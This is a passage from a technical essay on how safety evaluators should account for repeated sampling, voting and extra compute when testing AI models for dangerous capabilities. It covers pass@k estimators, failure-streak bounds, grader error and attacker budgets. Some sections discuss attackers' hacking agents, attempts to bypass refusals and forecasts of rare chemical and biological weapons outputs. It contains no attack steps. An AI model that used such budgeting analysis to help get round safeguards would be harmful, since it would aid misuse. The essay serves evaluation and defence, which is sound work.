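An attacker also does not have to keep the runs separate. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, compared lone agents with teams of ten that shared notes on a forum. They used 12 tasks in which a program scored every attempt, including one on browser security with scores from 0 to 16. A useful approximation for the best of N independent attempts is

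expected best score = mean + standard deviation × a(N)

where a(N) is about 1.5 for 10 attempts and 2.5 for 100. On the browser task, a single agent running a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 3.75, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The formula predicts a best score of about 5.6 for 100 such agents. One team of ten averaged 5.40, almost as much for a tenth of the cost. With ten teams, the predicted best is about 6.8, or 21% above the best of 100 lone agents. The measured advantage was 17%.

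Across the 12 tasks, 50 agents working alone achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 agents working alone did. A low pass@k that has stopped rising is therefore weak evidence that a team of the same agents would fail. Wang and colleagues also found that OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Sol scored high and varied little between runs, so repeated runs added little. This agrees with AISI's finding that newer models benefit less from parallel attempts.

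### When agents vote

If a task does end in a short answer, evaluators can take a vote among the answers from repeated runs, but the gains may be small. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. The agents could search for a document, read it or give a final answer. Each model answered every question ten times.

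| Model | One run (%) | Vote of three (%) | Vote of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 75.6 | 78.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 72.3 | 71.7 |

Voting over three runs added between 0 and 2 points. Mehta contrasts this with gains of 5 to 17 points in the original work on self-consistency, where models answered without tools. The proposed reason is that an early mistake, such as searching for the wrong person, misdirects the rest of the run.

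This explains why a single run fails to recover, but a vote fails only if many runs go wrong in the same way. There is some evidence that they do. Questions where the runs followed nearly the same path each time accounted for 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's, and Llama gained most from voting. However, agreement at the second step poorly predicted whether the majority answer would be right, so early mistakes may be only part of the explanation.

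Agreement was more useful for deciding which answers to trust. When all three runs gave the same answer, which happened on 54% to 62% of questions, Llama, Claude and GPT-5 were right 87% to 88% of the time. Gemini was right only 73% of the time when its runs agreed, barely more often than in a single run. Agreement had also failed as a guide for Bahuguna's small models on graduate-level science, so users would need to know how well it works for their own model and subject.

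Another option is to vote after every step, before a mistake can spread. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tried this with Google's Gemma 3 model on a long step-by-step task. Voting helped slightly, but letting the model reason before each step helped much more for the same number of tokens.

Most of Mehta's results come from questions about documents, answered with three simple tools, so voting among hacking agents could behave differently. But the size of the gain from voting hardly matters for hacking if the attacker can test each result.

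### Which gain should an evaluator worry about?

When a task itself shows whether an attempt succeeded, gains measured without a scorer understate the risk. If a model succeeds on a hacking task in 5% of runs, a vote among its results may add nothing, but an attacker needs only one success. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. The expected cost per success is the cost of a run divided by the chance of success, so at $10 and 5% it is $200. An evaluator should therefore look at pass@k, with runs long enough for the task, and disregard the result of a vote.

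Such a score is hard to interpret without the number and length of the runs. *CT0* (2026), which describes a security model, argues that a best-of-k score cannot be plotted on the same axis as a single-attempt score, because part of the difference comes from the extra computation. The test also needs enough difficult tasks, because more attempts cannot reveal much when a model already completes almost all of them. AISI found that, with 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on even the longest exercises in its narrower hacking suite.

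*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on capture-the-flag tasks rose with spending, but extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defensive security work. Evaluators therefore can't reliably predict from a test's subject how much repeated attempts will add.

Gains from repeated sampling without a scorer are the relevant concern when the user cannot check the result, as in much of biology and chemistry, even if the model works as an agent with tools. Pass@k would overstate the risk in these cases. A more useful estimate is the success rate the user would get by keeping the agent's last answer, taking a vote among several answers, or asking the model to choose one.

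Many long tasks have both kinds of step. An agent that analyses biological data can see whether its program runs and fix it if it does not, but a program that runs may still wrongly predict what will happen in a laboratory. The evaluator can reasonably allow repeated attempts with feedback on the programming, but telling the agent whether its biological conclusion is right would give it information that the malicious user does not have.

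## Can an evaluator compute a ceiling on what sampling could add?

An evaluator can't try every way of combining a model's answers, but can calculate the highest score possible for any method that picks one of them. Majority voting, self-judging and likelihood reranking all work this way, so they return a wrong answer whenever all k samples are wrong. On average, then, no such method can beat pass@k. If a model's pass@10 on a test is 35% and the capability threshold is 50%, a user who picks among ten samples will on average stay below the threshold, however well they pick.

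### Estimating pass@k

The obvious approach is to draw k samples per question and count the questions with at least one correct answer, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper on OpenAI's early programming model Codex, instead drew more samples than k and averaged over every possible set of k. If c of the n samples for a question are correct, the estimate is

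pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of sets of k that the evaluator could pick from the n samples, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those sets with no correct answer. With 2 correct answers among 20 samples, 24% of the sets of ten contain neither, so the estimated pass@10 is 76%. The evaluator does this for every question and averages the results.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it gives the true value on average, whereas the simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k tends to give values that are too low. Suppose a model is right half the time and the evaluator draws two samples to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 75%. The simpler formula gives 0%, 75% or 100%, depending on whether zero, one or two samples are correct, and averages only 62.5%. The unbiased estimator gives 0% if neither sample is correct and 100% otherwise, and averages 75%. An evaluator who used the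 simpler formula would tend to set the ceiling too low, and so could wrongly rule out a dangerous ability.

The ceiling can be far above what a user without a scorer would achieve. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5%, but choosing the sample with the highest average token probability solved only 44.5%. This selection method therefore achieved about a sixth of the possible gain.

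On short-answer mathematics the gap can be much smaller. When Komiyama and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B five samples per problem on AIME 2025, pass@5 was 91.0% and majority voting scored 85.4%. Other ways of choosing an answer, including picking one at random, scored between 76% and 83%.

The ceiling depends on the number of samples, so a ceiling for five samples does not apply to a user who draws fifty. It also depends on the temperature, because more varied samples are more likely to include a correct one. For one small Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample but 0.8 for pass@100. If users can change the temperature, an evaluator who measures pass@k only at the best temperature for a single sample may underestimate the ceiling.

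### Where pass@k stops being useful

A model that guesses at random on a four-option question is right 25% of the time. The chance that ten guesses include the correct letter is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. A model that knows none of the answers could therefore reach a pass@10 of 94% on such a test, which makes the ceiling too high to rule anything out.

For majority voting, the voting limit is a much more useful figure, because a vote among pure guesses is right only 25% of the time, however many guesses the user collects. This limit is not a strict maximum, since the score on some tests peaks after a few votes and then falls. The evaluator should also calculate the score for smaller numbers of votes and use the highest score.

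Self-judging on multiple-choice questions has no equally simple ceiling. A model that recognises good reasoning might pick a correct answer that only two of ten samples gave, so its score could exceed the voting limit. The evaluator has to run the method and mark the answers the model picks.

Guessing matters less when there are more possible answers. Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test requires the model to mark four to ten statements, all correctly. A model that marked them at random would get a four-statement question right once in 16 attempts and a ten-statement question right once in 1,024. Ten random attempts would include a fully correct answer 48% of the time on a four-statement question and 1% of the time on a ten-statement question. A low pass@10 on the longer questions is therefore quite informative.

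The ceiling also fails for methods that can produce an answer none of the samples contained, such as answer aggregation or voting on each statement separately. If three samples each get a different statement wrong, no sample is fully correct, but the majority vote is right on every statement. The average of several numerical predictions can also be more accurate than any one of them. No formula based on the original samples gives a ceiling for these methods, so the evaluator has to test them directly.

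If a more capable outside model judges the samples, the method is no longer scorer-free, and the score describes the two models together. Pass@k is still a ceiling if the judge only picks among the samples, but not if it corrects the answers or writes its own. Such a test can still be worthwhile if malicious users have access to the judge, but the evaluator should report the result separately and test the judge alone on the same questions.

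### Estimating the voting limit

An evaluator would need unlimited samples to measure the voting limit exactly. In practice, they draw perhaps 80 per question and check whether the most common answer is correct, which measures the score of an 80-sample vote. The two figures differ on questions where the leading answers are nearly tied, because chance can put the less probable one ahead.

The number of samples needed to tell two answers apart depends on their probabilities, u and v. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses a measure of how easy they are to separate:

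B = −ln(1 − (√u − √v)²)

The chance that the less probable answer appears at least as often as the more probable one in n samples is at most e^(−nB), so ln(20)/B samples are enough for 95% confidence.

| Probabilities of the two leading answers | Samples that guarantee 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | About 70 |
| 30% and 20% | About 300 |
| 55% and 45% | About 600 |
| 40% and 35% | About 1,800 |

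These numbers are conservative, and about half as many samples are usually enough. They are consistent with a rough rule in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, the paper on Google's Minerva, that 64 samples can resolve a gap of about 25 points. Both middle rows have a 10-point gap, but the 30–20 case needs half as many samples because the two leading answers get fewer votes, so the difference between them varies less by chance.

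Voting takes many samples when the two most likely answers have similar probabilities. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that, if the gap between those probabilities is Δ, a vote over 1/Δ² samples or fewer can still have a substantial chance of picking the wrong answer. For a gap of 5 percentage points, that is 400 samples. If the probabilities are exactly equal, no number of samples will settle the question.

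Evaluators can handle near-ties by reporting a range. As a rough test, they can call a question settled if the leading answer's margin over the runner-up is more than twice the square root of the two answers' combined votes. A result of 45 votes to 20 passes, because the margin is 25 and the cut-off is about 16. A result of 35 to 28 fails, because the margin is only 7 and the cut-off is again about 16. A near-tie between two wrong answers doesn't matter if the correct answer is far behind both.

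Suppose a 100-question test has 60 questions where the correct answer clearly leads, 25 where it clearly loses, and 15 that remain unsettled. The voting limit is then probably between 60% and 75%. To rule out a dangerous ability, the evaluator should use 75%.

The evaluator can also keep sampling only the unsettled questions. After each new answer, Komiyama and colleagues estimate the probability P that the current leader is the model's most probable answer, allowing for answers that have not yet appeared. They then calculate a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the samples support the current leader:

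Bayes factor ≈ s × P / (1 − P)

where s is the number of different answers so far. With two answers and P at 95%, the factor is 38. Sampling stops when the factor reaches a chosen level or the question reaches its maximum number of samples. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average of about ten samples per question scored as well as 100 samples on every question. Close questions still reach the maximum without a clear winner, so the evaluator should record which ones did.

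An evaluator can estimate the accuracy of a vote among fewer samples than are stored by averaging over every possible set of that size, as with pass@k. Suppose ten samples contain the correct answer A four times and the wrong answers B and C three times each. A has a majority in 40 of the 120 possible sets of three. In another 36, each answer appears once, so a random tie-break picks A in a third of those on average. The average accuracy is (40 + 12)/120, or 43%, compared with 40% for one sample.

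*Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) provides an efficient method for this calculation, called Plurality-U. The method needs the number of times each answer appeared, because the result of a vote depends on how much the wrong answers agree. For logs that record only whether each answer was correct, the paper derives the highest and lowest possible voting scores. On the graduate-level test SuperGPQA, also recording the answer options and how often the model gave no answer more than halved the range between those scores.

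More samples can make an evaluator very confident about which answer will win the vote, but the evaluator still needs the answer key to check whether that answer is correct.

### What can a run of failures rule out?

In hacking tests, where pass@k is the realistic measure, an evaluator may see no successes. The estimator then gives a pass@k of zero for every k, even though success may still be possible.

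OpenAI encountered this problem in 2025 with its cyber range, a set of simulated networks in which a model must carry out a complete attack. One scenario, Simple Privilege Escalation, requires the model to find a misconfiguration in a small network and use it to gain greater access. ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, failed all 16 original runs. When OpenAI later used 30 runs, the agent succeeded once.

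If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce such a streak at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate, and the matching bound on pass@k is

1 − 0.05^(k/n)

OpenAI's main measure for these scenarios is pass@12.

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on success per run | Upper bound on pass@12 |
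|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 89% |
| 30 | 10% | 70% |
| 100 | 3% | 30% |
| 341 | 0.9% | 10% |

The original 16 failures were therefore compatible with an 89% chance that an attacker with 12 attempts would succeed at least once. They also fit the later result, because a model that succeeds once in 30 runs on average would fail 16 times in a row 58% of the time.

One success in 30 runs gives an estimated pass@12 of 40%, because a random set of 12 of those runs has a 12 in 30 chance of including the successful one. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from about 2% to 85%, but the success does show that the model can complete the scenario.

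OpenAI calculates pass@12 from 16 runs for its capture-the-flag exercises. It says it records the measure "over the best set of rollouts", which is ambiguous. If OpenAI picks the 12 most successful runs, one success in 16 counts as a full pass, whereas the unbiased estimator would give 75%. Picking the best runs produces a higher score, so it is the more cautious method for ruling out an ability, but the two scores are not comparable.

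These calculations assume that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. If a broken tool made all 16 runs fail, evaluators would learn little more from them than from one. An attacker who studies a failed run and changes approach may do better than the formula predicts. Even a little human help can change the success rate. The reasoning version of GPT-5 solved none of the five scenarios unaided but occasionally solved two of them when OpenAI supplied a rough plan.

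The bound, like the pass@k formula, applies to one scenario at a time, so an evaluator cannot treat 30 failures on each of five scenarios as 150 failures on one.

### Forecasting more attempts than the evaluator can run

The unbiased estimator works only if the evaluator has drawn at least k samples per question. To predict pass@1,000 from 50 samples, they have to make an assumption about how difficulty varies between questions. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that the model's success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, α and β. They find the α and β that best explain the number of successes on each question, then calculate

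predicted pass@k = 1 − Be(α, β + k) / Be(α, β)

where Be is the beta function, which most statistics software includes.

For example, two tests might both have an average single-attempt score of 5%. With α = 1 and β = 19, the questions are all fairly hard but few are nearly impossible, and pass@100 is 84%. With α = 0.1 and β = 1.9, the model solves a few questions quite often but almost never solves most of the others, so pass@100 is only 34%. The forecast depends largely on how many questions have success rates close to zero, which is hard to estimate from a small number of samples.

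Kazdan and colleagues therefore give more of the samples to hard questions. Each new attempt goes to the question with the fewest successes so far, or, if several are tied, to the one among them with the fewest attempts. They tested the method on programming problems, mathematics problems and attempts to bypass a model's refusals, using existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem. Their forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts were generally closer to the true values than those of two earlier methods. For some models, the average squared error was more than ten times smaller.

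The earlier methods also failed in ways that matter for safety. Fitting a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic axes sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The other method, which sorted success rates into bins before fitting a curve, consistently underestimated pass@k for large k.

The beta model has weaknesses too. It cannot represent a group of questions that the language model will never solve, and with few samples these look the same as questions solved once in a thousand attempts. In a simulated test where half the problems were impossible, spreading the samples evenly across problems made the forecast too high. Kazdan and colleagues also assume independent attempts with fixed success rates, which excludes attackers who learn from feedback. They could not measure success rates below about one in 10,000 with their data.

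Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address a related problem. They forecast what happens when users try many different requests, where Kazdan and colleagues repeat the same ones. A model might refuse a dangerous request in almost every wording, for instance, but be much more likely to answer one unusual version. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each test request produces the harmful output.
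2. Take the ten requests with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of how rare such requests are.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest probability among a much larger number of requests.

Suppose the highest probability is typically 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) among 100 requests and 1 in 1,000 (10^−3) among 1,000 requests. The exponent is now three-quarters as large. If it keeps shrinking by that factor with every tenfold increase in requests, as the method requires, the highest probability would be about 0.6% for 10,000 requests and 2% for 100,000.

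Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

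A tenfold error is large when an evaluator is deciding whether a model is below a threshold. If the true probability of success on a request is 1% per attempt, at least one of twelve attempts will succeed 11% of the time. An evaluator would calculate 1% from a forecast of 0.1%, and 72% from a forecast of 10%. These forecasts are better for warning that a rare output will probably appear in wide use than for setting a precise ceiling.

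Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from token probabilities but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. But an answer can contain the keyword without giving instructions that work. The method also assumes that future requests resemble the test requests, which may not hold if attackers adapt theirs.

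### How grading errors add up

On tests with free-form answers, another model often does the marking, and it sometimes accepts a wrong answer. If it does this with probability f each time, independently, the chance that it accepts at least one of N wrong answers is

1 − (1 − f)^N

Accepting wrong answers inflates pass@k, because one accepted answer is enough to count the question as solved. McFadyen and colleagues measured how often this happened on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, marked the answers. They re-marked a subset with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and used the answers on which the two agreed as a reference. GPT-4o-mini had accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers, a rate of about 0.05%. The 95% confidence interval is 0.01% to 0.26%, so the true rate could be five times higher.

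| Wrong answers marked | Chance of at least one false acceptance at 0.05% | At 0.26% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 23% |

At ten samples, even the higher rate would add little compared with the 19-point gain that McFadyen and colleagues measured from splitting the budget into ten runs. At 100 samples, it could produce a gain of that size by itself on questions the model never answers correctly. The true inflation is probably lower, because the grading errors were not independent. Three of the 20 questions in the subset accounted for 96% of the disagreements, and errors concentrated on a few questions affect fewer questions than independent errors would.

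GPT-4o-mini also rejected 22 of 184 correct answers (12%). These rejections lower a single-sample score noticeably but affect pass@k less if the model gives several correct answers to the same question. Part of the measured gain from repeated sampling may therefore come from the grader having more chances to accept a correct answer.

Majority voting, self-judging and answer aggregation largely avoid the build-up of false acceptances because the evaluator marks only one final answer per question, however many samples went into it.

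Errors on partial-credit tests can be more serious. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini scored 17% of the compared answers more than 0.20 too high and 18% more than 0.20 too low, on a scale from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out over many submissions, which is true of an average score. But pass@k counts a task as solved if any run passes the cut-off, so scores that are too high matter more than scores that are too low. If the errors were independent, a task whose ten answers all deserved scores 0.20 below the cut-off would still have about an 84% chance of being counted as solved. That chance would be lower if the grader repeated its errors on the same question, but some of HealthBench's 28-point gain from ten runs may still be due to grading noise.

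The evaluator can limit the problem by having an expert or a stronger model check the answers that turned a question from unsolved to solved. There should be few such answers when a model's score is low enough to be near the threshold for ruling out an ability.

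## How many samples should an evaluation draw?

The number of samples an evaluator draws can determine whether a model scores above or below the capability threshold. Evaluators could draw as many samples as the product offers a paying customer, as many as a particular kind of attacker could afford, or as many as it takes for the score to stop rising. They could also measure the score over a range of sample counts and extrapolate to larger ones. The easiest rule is to draw as many as the evaluator can afford, but an evaluator's budget covers a very different amount of work from an attacker's.

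### What the evaluator pays and what the user pays

Suppose a test has 200 questions, each sample takes 10,000 tokens including the model's reasoning, and the provider charges $10 per million tokens. One sample then costs 10 cents. An evaluator who draws 64 samples for every question pays $1,280, while a user who draws 64 samples for the one question they need answered pays $6.40.

| Samples per question | User's cost for one question | Evaluator's cost for 200 questions |
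|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.10 | $20 |
| 10 | $1 | $200 |
| 64 | $6.40 | $1,280 |
| 360 | $36 | $7,200 |
| 1,000 | $100 | $20,000 |

The evaluator also has to pay again for every other test and every new version of the model. For this test, $200 covers ten samples per question, at a dollar a question, and anyone willing to spend more can draw more. The evaluator's budget therefore doesn't show how many samples an attacker could afford.

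Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that someone who cares about only a few tasks can afford far more computing power on each, perhaps 100,000 times more. One of his examples is a thief who steals a model to get information about chemical or biological weapons. The thief does not need to serve millions of customers, so a high cost per answer is not much of a deterrent.

For majority voting, the difference in cost matters less than it appears to from the table, because the top of the evaluator's range for the voting limit is a reasonable ceiling even for users with much larger budgets.

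The difference matters much more for hacking, where the attacker needs only one success. As calculated earlier, an evaluator needs 341 failures in a row to show that an attacker has less than a 10% chance of succeeding in 12 attempts. At $10 per run, the attacker's 12 attempts cost $120 and the evaluator's 341 cost $3,410. Running 341 attempts on each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag exercises would cost about $242,000.

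### Matching the product or the attacker

Official guidance gives some support for matching the number of samples to the product. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that test conditions reflect real use as far as is practical. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. However, the paper's example is a customer-service application, where the test should imitate a typical customer, whereas a misuse test should imitate an attacker.

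An evaluator should test at least a product's strongest setting, such as a mode that runs several lines of reasoning. This is only a minimum because users can also send the same question repeatedly. Even a limit of 100 messages a day allows 3,000 in a month, and people who run an open model on their own computers face no such limit.

To match an attacker, the evaluator has to assume a budget and a number of questions:

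samples per question = budget / (number of questions × cost per sample)

An attacker with $500 and 100 questions could draw 50 samples per question at 10 cents each, but would probably spend more on the hard questions. If 90 of the questions are easy enough to ask once, those cost $9, and the remaining $491 buys 491 samples for each of the ten hard ones. An evaluator who drew 50 samples per question would draw only about a tenth as many as the attacker on the questions where sampling is most likely to matter.

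In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (May 2026), Cerruti argues that the assumptions behind a safety test should include this kind of spending. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers. Cerruti points out that attackers can try many versions of a prompt, use other models to improve them, and spend more where they are making progress. Spending large sums may be rational for them if the payoff is large enough. Cerruti therefore wants safety claims to include the conditions under which they hold. For repeated sampling, a developer might state that a model stays below the threshold for users who draw up to 100 samples per question.

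An attacker's budget is hard to know, but some plausible budgets are small. In its discussion of hacking agents, Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* considers an adversary with eight GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $36. At the prices above, $36 would buy 360 samples for one question. If the score is far below the threshold at both 50 and 500 samples, the evaluator doesn't need to decide which budget is more realistic.

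### Stopping when the score stops rising

Another approach is to keep doubling the budget until the score barely changes. McFadyen and colleagues use the last doubling to estimate how fast a score is still growing:

growth rate = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues call growth "weak" if it is below 1. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, this means the last doubling of tokens added less than about 0.3 points. If growth stayed below 1, a user with 1,000 times the evaluator's token budget would gain less than 3 points. An evaluator can therefore choose the cut-off by deciding how much further gain the safety margin can allow for.

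On a 200-question test, 0.3 points is less than one question, so whether the score meets the cut-off can easily depend on chance. Suppose the last doubling added 0.2 points, plus or minus 1.5. The true gain could be as high as 1.7 points, or 5.6 points per tenfold increase. A cautious evaluator would use the higher figure and keep sampling.

The rule can also lead an evaluator to stop too early. In an earlier example, a model's voting score dipped over the first five votes but ended up far higher. An evaluator who stopped at the first doubling without a gain would have missed the rise. Requiring at least 25 votes before applying the rule would have prevented this, though other tests may need more.

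A curve may also be flat for one way of using extra compute but not for another. McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits and caps on steps can flatten a curve artificially. On the medical test HealthBench, giving a run more than 16,000 tokens hardly helped any model, but extra submissions and extra runs both raised the score. Evaluators should therefore test the effects of longer reasoning and additional samples separately.

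For long agent runs, AISI and the security company Irregular suggest calculating the cost per success at several run lengths and looking for the cheapest. Very short runs rarely succeed, and very long ones spend money on attempts that have already gone wrong. Suppose 2% of runs succeed with a $2 limit, 20% with a $10 limit and 40% with a $40 limit. If every run uses its full budget, a success costs on average $100, $50 and $100 respectively.

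The $10 limit is the most economical for an attacker with many similar targets. But an attacker who needs to get into one particular network may have to pay for the $40 runs, because the model completes some tasks only in long attempts. So the budget with the lowest cost per success is a poor guide to the hardest task a model can complete.

### Measuring a range and extrapolating

If an evaluator cannot afford a large enough token budget, they can measure the success rate at several smaller ones and project the trend. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its hacking tasks. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. If the trend held, two more doublings, to 200 million tokens,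 would raise the rate to about 41%.

Forecasts from runs that use less compute might not hold, and AISI still lists such forecasting as an open problem. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. Below such a budget, a low score could just mean that the evaluator stopped the model too soon.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that recent progress makes dangerous-capability evaluations much harder. His argument concerns abilities that models learn in training, such as reasoning at length or working in teams. He defines N so that 99% of the training compute was spent on tasks that each used less than N compute. In the first kind of scaling, extra compute per task helps only up to about N. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scaled this way.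 In the second kind, "compute extrapolation", a model keeps improving with more compute per task than it used in training. He believes that AI companies began to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

Tillman describes compute extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement stops, and he suspects it is often extremely high or does not exist. The slope is the actual gain beyond N divided by the gain predicted from the earlier part of the curve. If the curve predicts a rise from 50% to 60% between N and 10N, but the model reaches only 56%, the slope is 0.6.

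With compute extrapolation, scores may keep rising well past N, and the rate may change along the way, so even an evaluator who knows N can't assume that testing up to N is enough. Outsiders usually don't know N, because they can't see how much compute a company used per task in training.

Ord was somewhat more optimistic about limits in 2025. He wrote that gains from test-time compute often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and that pushing past these plateaus takes substantial research and engineering, which he said companies were already doing. If Tillman is right, a plateau measured on last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

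Majority voting is easier to project because the user applies it from outside the model, which is why Tillman treats it separately from learned methods. With enough samples, the score approaches the voting limit however the developer trained the model. But that limit applies only to samples of a given length. For the price of 64 samples of 10,000 tokens, a user could buy six of 100,000 tokens, and the longer reasoning might change the most common answer. An evaluator should therefore estimate the voting limit at the greatest reasoning length users can select, and at a shorter one to see how much the length matters.

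### Getting the same information for less

Evaluators are often short of time as well as money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that testers say they sometimes get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Several testers may also have to share one rate-limited connection. The 200-question test with 64 samples needs 128 million tokens, which would take more than five days at 1 million tokens an hour.

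The evaluator can save time and money by testing only some of the questions, as McFadyen and colleagues did. Testing a random 50 of the 200 questions would cost $320 instead of $1,280, but the estimate of the gain would be less certain. If the gain from voting varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points with 200 questions and 8 with 50. Many of the voting gains in earlier sections were smaller than 8 points.

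A two-stage design loses less. The evaluator draws eight samples for each of the 200 questions, which costs $160, and then 56 more for each of a random 50, which costs $280, for a total of $440. The full set gives the score for an eight-sample vote, and the 50 questions show how much the score changes between eight votes and 64. That change probably varies less between questions than the whole gain does, so a smaller set can estimate it fairly well.

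The evaluator can also stop early on questions where the vote is clear. The safest rule is to stop when the runner-up could not catch up even if it received every remaining vote. With a limit of 64 samples, this happens after 33 identical answers. This rule never changes the result, but it saves at most about half the samples.

Statistical rules, such as the Bayes factor that Komiyama and colleagues use, can stop sampling much sooner. Suppose 120 questions use 10 samples each before they settle, 50 use 30, and the other 30 use the full 64. The evaluator draws 4,620 samples and pays $462, and at 1 million tokens an hour the test takes just under two days. The rule has to allow for the evaluator checking the votes repeatedly, because chance can produce a clear early lead. If two answers are equally likely, the first five samples all agree one time in 16.

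However, if evaluators stop early on a question, after only ten samples, they cannot estimate pass@64 for it or give the model a pool of 64 answers to judge. Evaluators who want to test several scorer-free methods should draw the full number of samples on at least a random subset of questions.

In hacking exercises, the evaluator can stop at the first success and record which attempt it was. The share of exercises solved by the fifth attempt then estimates pass@5, and the same data give an estimate for any other number of attempts up to the limit. Stopping early saves little on a weak model, because most of the money is spent on exercises it never solves.

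### Would anyone really draw this many samples?

An evaluation that draws a very large number of samples may not reflect how anyone actually uses the model. A novice with a question about growing a virus may not think to send it 64 times, let alone 1,000, and count how often each answer appears. If evaluators assume that novices do this, developers may impose safeguards that hinder legitimate biologists without stopping anyone dangerous.

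This objection applies more strongly to expensive agent runs than to voting on short answers, where a simple script can send the question and count the replies, and 64 samples cost little. For expensive runs, AISI replies that tokens get cheaper over time, so abilities that are too expensive to use at first may become affordable later. If prices halved every year, a $1,000 run would cost $250 after two years. An evaluator whose conclusion had to hold for those two years would need to test with four times the budget that an attacker could afford at release.

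By then, the attacker might prefer a newer model that gives better answers without so much sampling. But newer models may have stronger safeguards, which would leave the older one attractive. If later tests look worse, a developer can add safeguards to a model it runs on its own servers, or withdraw it. It cannot recall an open model that people have already downloaded, so the case for testing large sampling budgets is stronger before an open release.

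### What developers should publish

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as a function of compute instead of at a single budget. The low end of the curve shows what people with little money could do, and the high end what well-resourced groups could do. They also ask evaluators to document choices such as the number of submissions and whether the model received feedback, and to compare successive models over the same wide range of budgets. The AI researcher Noam Brown made a similar proposal at a 2026 machine-learning conference. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* also calls for companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use.

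For repeated sampling, plotting scores against the number of samples takes almost no extra computation, because the evaluator can calculate both voting scores and pass@k from stored answers. Plotting both lets readers find the scores at the number of samples they consider realistic and see how much depends on being able to recognise a correct answer. Self-judging and answer aggregation need new model calls for each number of samples, so an evaluator might test them only at 4, 16 and 64 samples.

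*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), developed with advice from 23 experts, is the closest thing to a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Its summary checklist has no separate entry for repeated sampling, but several entries cover it. Developers should describe how they drew out the model's best performance, state how many times they ran the test, and give the uncertainty along with representative figures such as the mean and maximum. They should also report results under alternative test conditions, which could include different numbers of samples. Under another entry, they should state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out.

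Official guidance is less specific. In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released a draft guide to automated tests of language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which built on that draft, advises evaluators to balance the number of questions and trials against their budget. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

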